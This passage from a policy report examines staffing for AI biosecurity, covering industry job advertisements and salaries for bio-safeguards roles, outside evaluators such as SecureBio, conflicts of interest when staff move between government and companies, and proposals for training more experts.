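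The supply could also stop for reasons that neither the lab nor the company controls. An American order like the one that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 could cut the British lab off in the middle of an outbreak, unless the two governments had agreed on an exemption. Having several suppliers would give only limited protection, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American. The lab would be safer if it kept an open model it could run on its own computers, even a somewhat weaker one.

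Another worry is that the lab may become reluctant to criticise the companies that support it. Matt Clifford, who advised the prime minister on AI before joining Anthropic, publicly welcomed the lab on the company's behalf. This was not improper, but it shows how closely connected government and AI companies are. The companies' support could also steer the lab towards problems that large AI models can help with, at the expense of cheaper measures such as better ventilation or larger stocks of protective equipment.

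How much this matters depends on what the lab does. A vaccine it designs with Claude will work or fail in trials Anthropic does not control, so the company's support is unlikely to corrupt the result. A judgement about whether Claude is safe to release would be much easier to influence. The British government should therefore keep such judgements at UK AISI and publish the terms of the companies' support. If the government later asks the lab to test its sponsors' models, it should first replace the sponsors' credits with public money.

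## The staff that companies and independent evaluators need

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will have to compete for scientists with the companies that are giving it credits. In July 2026 Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse of its models, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). The jobs dealt with threats ranging from nuclear weapons to financial scams, so only some would have suited a biologist. Anthropic says it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety, but that figure also covers much more than biology. Job advertisements are a better guide to the biological work, though the staff a company advertises for may differ from the staff it has.

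### The jobs inside a developer

Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) divides the work of making a model safe into four steps: threat modelling, evaluations, mitigations and monitoring. Threat modelling means working out who might misuse a model and how. According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Threat Modeler Lead, Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and Explosives*, Google DeepMind wants a specialist in London to lead this work and help turn the scenarios into tests. The person has to understand attackers as well as biology. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, sprayed a vaccine strain over a city, which a virologist who imagined a perfectly competent attacker would not have predicted.

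Google DeepMind has also advertised for a senior virologist with extensive wet-lab experience to build and maintain tests. A higher post, *Principal Virologist, Responsible Development and Innovation, DeepMind*, involves running the most advanced tests and explaining the results to executives. Applicants need a doctorate in virology or equivalent experience, a background in high-containment laboratories, and 15 years of work with dangerous pathogens in national security, defence or biosecurity. Most people with that record have probably worked for a government or one of its contractors, so filling the post may well take an expert out of public service.

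Someone then has to judge the model's answers. OpenAI wants its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* to have at least eight years' technical experience of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The specialist decides what counts as a successful attack on the model, checks the quality of red teams' reports and turns them into short judgements of risk. The specialist also runs OpenAI's bio bounty, a $50,000 programme that, according to Hindustan Times, invites vetted outsiders to try to break the company's biological safeguards. This involves helping to choose the participants, revising the questions they try to get the model to answer, and judging how serious and novel each weakness is before OpenAI pays for it.

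Building mitigations requires people who can both recognise dangerous biology and write software. In 2025, Anthropic advertised for a *Research/Engineer Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem)* to build classifiers that tell legitimate research from weapons development. It hoped for experience with dangerous pathogens and with training language models, but urged people who lacked some of the skills to apply because biology with machine learning is "a rare combination". Engineers also need to know what a filter should block before they can build a good one, and OpenAI has a separate post for a specialist who writes the rules on how its models should handle biological and chemical requests.

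Once a model is in use, staff must review the conversations that its filters flag. Applicants for Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Bio Harms* need a degree in a biological subject or relevant work experience, and must have enforced rules on a large online platform. The amount of work depends mostly on false alarms. If a classifier raises 10,000 a month and an analyst spends 15 minutes on each, reviewing them takes 2,500 hours a month. That is full-time work for about 16 people, who would cost around $4 million a year at the salaries Anthropic offers. If software could safely dismiss nine in ten false alarms, two people would be enough. This helps explain why Anthropic also wants its analysts to design automated review systems.

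Investigators handle the more serious cases. For its *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator* role, Anthropic wants a specialist in biological or chemical defence who can also search large data sets, trace a user's behaviour over time and deal with government agencies. It counts an active Top Secret clearance as an advantage. The clearance alone would not entitle the investigator to see intelligence, because an agency would still have to agree that he or she needed it. But someone who has worked with secret reports is more likely to know which agency to call and what details it could act on.

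Developers also have to decide which scientists may use their models' restricted biological abilities. OpenAI wants its *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager* to have seven or more years' experience, or equivalent depth, and to think about "actor, environment, and trajectory" as well as the wording of a request. That means asking who the user is, what institution supervises the work and how the requests are changing. Dario Amodei suggests in The Irish Times that AI companies could "piggyback" on pharmaceutical companies' existing protocols for dangerous material. That would save a lot of work with large companies but help less with a university group or a start-up that has no such protocols. It would also miss some insiders. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the sender would have passed any check of his employer and qualifications.

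OpenAI's policy manager and several of the other specialists also advise on releases. Google DeepMind's *Chemist*, an advertisement for a similar post in chemistry, calls the role "pivotal in deciding when and how" the company releases its most advanced systems, but the contract lasts only 12 months. Someone hoping for a new contract may find it hard to argue against a launch that colleagues have worked on for a year. Companies could reduce this pressure by giving permanent contracts to anyone whose advice may delay a product.

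| Post | Employer | Experience wanted | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal virologist | Google DeepMind | Virology doctorate or equivalent; 15 years with dangerous pathogens | $307,000–427,000 |
| Research scientist, biology and chemistry (2025) | Anthropic | Biology or chemistry, with machine learning | $280,000–340,000 |
| Red teaming specialist | OpenAI | 8 years with weapons-related risks | $158,400–320,000 |
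| Policy manager | OpenAI | 7 years in biosecurity, life sciences or policy enforcement, or equivalent | $261,000–290,000 |
| Threat investigator | Anthropic | Biological or chemical defence, with data analysis | $230,000–290,000 |

The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists pay of $245,000 to $285,000 for Anthropic's enforcement analyst and $375,000 to $455,000 for the manager who leads the company's investigations into weapons misuse.

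These salaries weaken the argument that governments can attract virologists simply by paying more than universities do. The top of Google DeepMind's range is more than double UK AISI's highest technical salary of about $195,000, even without the 30 per cent target bonus and shares. The comparison is not exact, since the Google DeepMind post is in the United States and requires much more experience. Axios concludes that talent is "flocking to the private sector instead of government", but its evidence is job openings and salaries, which do not show how many people have left public service.

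### The work that companies buy in

Some tasks need people or equipment that a developer would use only occasionally. Jasper Götting, head of AI research at SecureBio, says in The Irish Times that finding a jump in biological ability would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". Active Site needed a laboratory, 153 beginners and independent assessors for its eight-week trial. If a developer kept all this permanently, most of it would sit idle between trials. Readers would also have more reason to doubt a result from staff whose company wanted to release the model.

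Expert baselines, the human scores against which testers compare a model, also call for many people for a short time. Suppose that virologists' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of their average is

15 ÷ √n

where n is the number of virologists. With the four that a company might employ, it would be 7.5 points, and with 36 outsiders it would be 2.5. The company's own virologists may also have helped to write the questions, which would make their scores useless as a baseline.

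Companies also need outsiders with weapons expertise because few people have spent a career on defence against biological weapons, and most of those who have cannot take their classified files to a new employer. These experts can judge a model's answers while staying at a government laboratory. Anthropic said in 2025 that its team tested uplift through partnerships with government laboratories and private companies. Google DeepMind counts more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups in the year to July 2026, though some concern detecting and responding to outbreaks.

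Evaluators have also become significant employers. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that their team tripled in 2025, adding virologists, machine learning researchers, software engineers and policy staff, but they do not give its total headcount. The team sets expert baselines, checks the quality of other people's tests and assesses whole models before release.

Its money comes from several places:

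- a grant of several years from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder
- grants from what appears to be the Frontier Model Forum
- fees from developers that license its tests
- a research contract with CAISI and a share in a contract with the EU's AI Office

With this mixture, SecureBio could probably survive losing one customer, which makes it easier to report bad news. But the philanthropic money is not entirely separate from the industry, because Coefficient Giving's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Red Queen Bio, another evaluator that The Irish Times mentions, has a closer link to the industry, because OpenAI led a $15 million investment in it in November 2025.

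SecureBio also provides lists of dangerous topics, which developers use to remove material from training data. Mueller and Donoughe say that several frontier models were designed with the help of these lists. If SecureBio then tests one of those models, it is partly checking its own work. After the Enron scandal, Congress dealt with a similar problem by barring accounting firms from designing the financial systems of clients they audit. Applying the same rule to AI immediately could do more harm than good, because so few organisations can either design safeguards or test them well. A developer could at least name everyone who worked on a model's safeguards and have a different team test those safeguards.

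Contracts also determine what the public learns. SecureBio published its finding that GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer high-risk prompts than the best models, so an evaluator can sometimes release results that are unfavorable to a developer. But Anthropic described the work of several of its contractors in its own system card, where readers have to rely on Anthropic's summary. Mueller and Donoughe name SecureBio's sources of income but not the publication terms in its contracts. A good contract would let the evaluator publish its conclusions by a fixed date and let the developer remove only information hazards and genuine trade secrets.

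Some tests have to stay private even under a generous contract. SecureBio has not released three of its newer question sets, on molecular biology, human pathogens and expert-level biology. Publishing them would let developers train models on the answers, deliberately or by accident. But because the sets are private, other scientists cannot check them for bad questions, so SecureBio's reputation depends on the care of a fairly small staff.

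### Small firms and university laboratories

A university group that builds a protein-design model may be just a professor and a few students. It can't pay $300,000 for a virologist, and it has no threat investigators because it doesn't know who downloads the model. This lack of staff matters because, according to Hindustan Times, even a relatively small biology model can design new viruses or toxins if its makers train it on good enough genetic or structural data.

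Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025), in *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, found that even some AI companies struggled to decide which biological threats to test for. They recommend that the government identify the abilities most likely to lead to a mass-casualty event and help develop a standard set of tests for them. Outside evaluators could then run the tests, so a small developer would not need its own experts to design them. They also want guidance for universities and companies that would extend the government's oversight of risky pathogen research to work done on computers.

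Existing chatbot tests are of little use for a genome model, because a tester has to examine the sequences the model produces. Hopkins and colleagues add that when developers measure how well their own tool works, they cannot be expected to test for purely hostile uses, such as designing sequences that evade DNA suppliers' checks. Someone with security training has to think of those uses and build the tests.

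Sharing one team would take far fewer specialists than requiring every maker to hire its own. Suppose testing one tool takes a specialist four weeks. Testing the 57 advanced tools that Chan and colleagues discuss would then take 228 weeks, about a year's work for five people. If each tool's maker instead employed one half-time specialist, the total would be equivalent to more than 28 full-time posts. Testing all 1,107 known tools would occupy about 96 people for a year, so even a shared team would have to choose which ones to examine. UK AISI's machine learning researcher already makes that choice for the models the institute studies.

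### Moves between government, evaluators and companies

The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists jobs at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, RAND and UK AISI on one page. A virologist could reasonably apply to at least two of them, and several people have moved between these kinds of employer.

Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, describes her career in a RAND podcast (2026). She took a doctorate in cancer research and moved into policy about six months before the COVID-19 pandemic, which led her to specialise in biosecurity. She worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, then at NIST, where she built up the government's capacity to test AI models. At RAND she works in a centre with biologists, AI engineers and policy analysts.

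NIST lost an experienced leader when Guerra left for RAND, but the government can still benefit from some of her knowledge. RAND is a non-profit that does much of its work for the government, and she can now explain publicly what an official might have had to keep inside an agency. However, she can no longer make decisions for the government, and her successors cannot ask her about a confidential test as easily as they could ask a colleague.

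Chen Bo Calvin Zhang moved from an evaluator to a developer. He was at Scale AI when he and his colleagues published their study of novices in February 2026, and according to Hindustan Times he has been a research programme manager at OpenAI since June. OpenAI gains someone who knows how to compare people working with and without a model, a skill developers badly need. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected the study, and the large uplift it found was unflattering to the industry. Scale AI already had ties to that industry, since it sells data and services to AI developers and Meta owns almost half of it.

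According to Reid, Matt Clifford, who previously worked in government, now leads Anthropic's international affairs. Moves like his worry critics most because a former adviser knows which officials matter and how they make decisions. Such moves can also help a company understand what a government needs from a test. This knowledge is valuable if the company uses it to give officials better evidence, but the company could also do harm by using it to avoid an unwelcome rule.

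The conflict of interest can begin before an official changes jobs. One who hopes to work for Anthropic may assess Claude less strictly, perhaps without noticing. American law restricts former officials from representing a new employer to the government on specific matters they handled, but it generally lets them advise that employer behind the scenes. A waiting period before taking the new job would be stricter, but it would also discourage recruits, because a virologist who had to spend a year without pay after leaving UK AISI might never join.

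A short paid waiting period seems a reasonable compromise for technical staff. Details of an unreleased model's weaknesses become much less useful within months, as the developer replaces the model. Senior officials who set policy should wait longer, because their contacts and knowledge of the government's plans stay useful for longer. An agency should also stop staff from testing a company's models as soon as they start discussing a job there.

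Rapid turnover has a simple cost. If everyone leaves after the same average time, then

recruits needed each year = number of posts ÷ average years in post

A team of 20 specialists must hire ten people a year if each stays for two years, but only five if each stays for four. Doubling how long people stay would therefore help a small agency about as much as doubling the number of qualified applicants, and the agency would also keep people who remember why earlier tests failed.

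### Ways to enlarge the pool

Moving experts between employers does not increase their number. Hopkins and colleagues report that leading developers see a "desperate need" for people with deep knowledge of both AI and fields such as biology. They recommend educational programmes that combine AI and biology, such as specialised certificates, with an emphasis on red teaming, evaluation and reducing risks. They hope these programmes would also supply staff for a larger market of independent evaluators, which the government could certify. They do not estimate how many people the programmes should train or what the training would cost.

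Fellowships work fastest for people who already have most of the skills. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress and federal agencies since 1973 and has reported that roughly half stay in policy work afterwards. This is encouraging, but applicants are already interested in policy, and some would have moved into it without the fellowship. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has run a part-time biosecurity fellowship since 2012 that lets fellows keep their jobs. It helps them make contacts across sectors, but they would not learn to run an AI evaluation without practical work.

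Teaching biologists about machine learning is probably quicker than teaching engineers enough biology. Google DeepMind requires its principal virologist to have years of experience with dangerous pathogens, but lists basic coding only as a preference. A few months of training would let many virologists run an existing test and discuss its design with an engineer. This is easier than it was in 2023 because AI models can write much of the code. Guerra's move from cancer research to AI testing is another reason for optimism about retraining biologists.

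Engineers need only basic training in biosecurity. A short course can teach them what counts as an information hazard and when to call a virologist, though not how to judge whether a virus would grow. BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit, has offered free online courses in biosecurity. Employers could add a few days in a laboratory, where engineers would see how often a correct written procedure fails.

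Organisations can also pair specialists instead of hiring people who know both subjects. Frontier Design Group paired biologists with people skilled in using language models for its exercise on Mythos 5.1, and an agency could do the same with permanent staff. A pair costs two salaries, but two specialists are much easier to find than one person with both skills. Each would learn from the other, so after a year or two the agency might have two people who could train the next recruits.

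Paid staff exchanges would help companies and governments understand each other's evidence. A virologist from Google DeepMind who spent a year at UK AISI would learn how officials use a test result, but might also see unreleased models from OpenAI. UK AISI could prevent that by limiting the visitor to test design or open models. An official who went to a developer would learn what its usage logs contain and what its filters miss. The developer would control what the official saw, so its trade secrets would be safer, but the official might come back favouring the company. If the government paid for both kinds of exchange, visitors would have one less reason to favour the company.

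A reserve list could give an agency access to experts it needs only for a few weeks a year. JASON, a group of American scientists with security clearances, has studied secret problems for the government since 1960, mostly during the summer. An agency could likewise clear 50 virologists, doctors and engineers in advance. Paying each of them $1,500 a day for ten days a year would cost $750,000, a little more than the cost of two full-time technical employees at CAISI. That excludes the cost of clearances and secure rooms. The experts would need regular exercises to keep up with the models, and would have to declare any consulting for developers. The agency could not rely on them completely, because hospitals and laboratories would also need many of them during an outbreak.

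Joint degrees would take longest but could increase the number of experts most. George Mason University already offers a master's degree and a doctorate in biodefence, and many universities teach computational biology, so a combined course could build on existing teaching. Even so, a two-year master's programme that first admitted students in autumn 2027 would produce no graduates until 2029. By then, AI agents might run many of today's tests, so the course should concentrate on designing experiments and judging evidence instead of on particular software.

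The government could pay for places on such a course in return for a period of public service. It has done this in cybersecurity since 2001 through the CyberCorps programme, whose students must generally work for the government for as long as it funded their studies. In 2025, cuts and hiring freezes left many graduates unable to find the government jobs they had promised to take, and some faced repaying their scholarships. A biosecurity version would need to reserve posts before admitting students.
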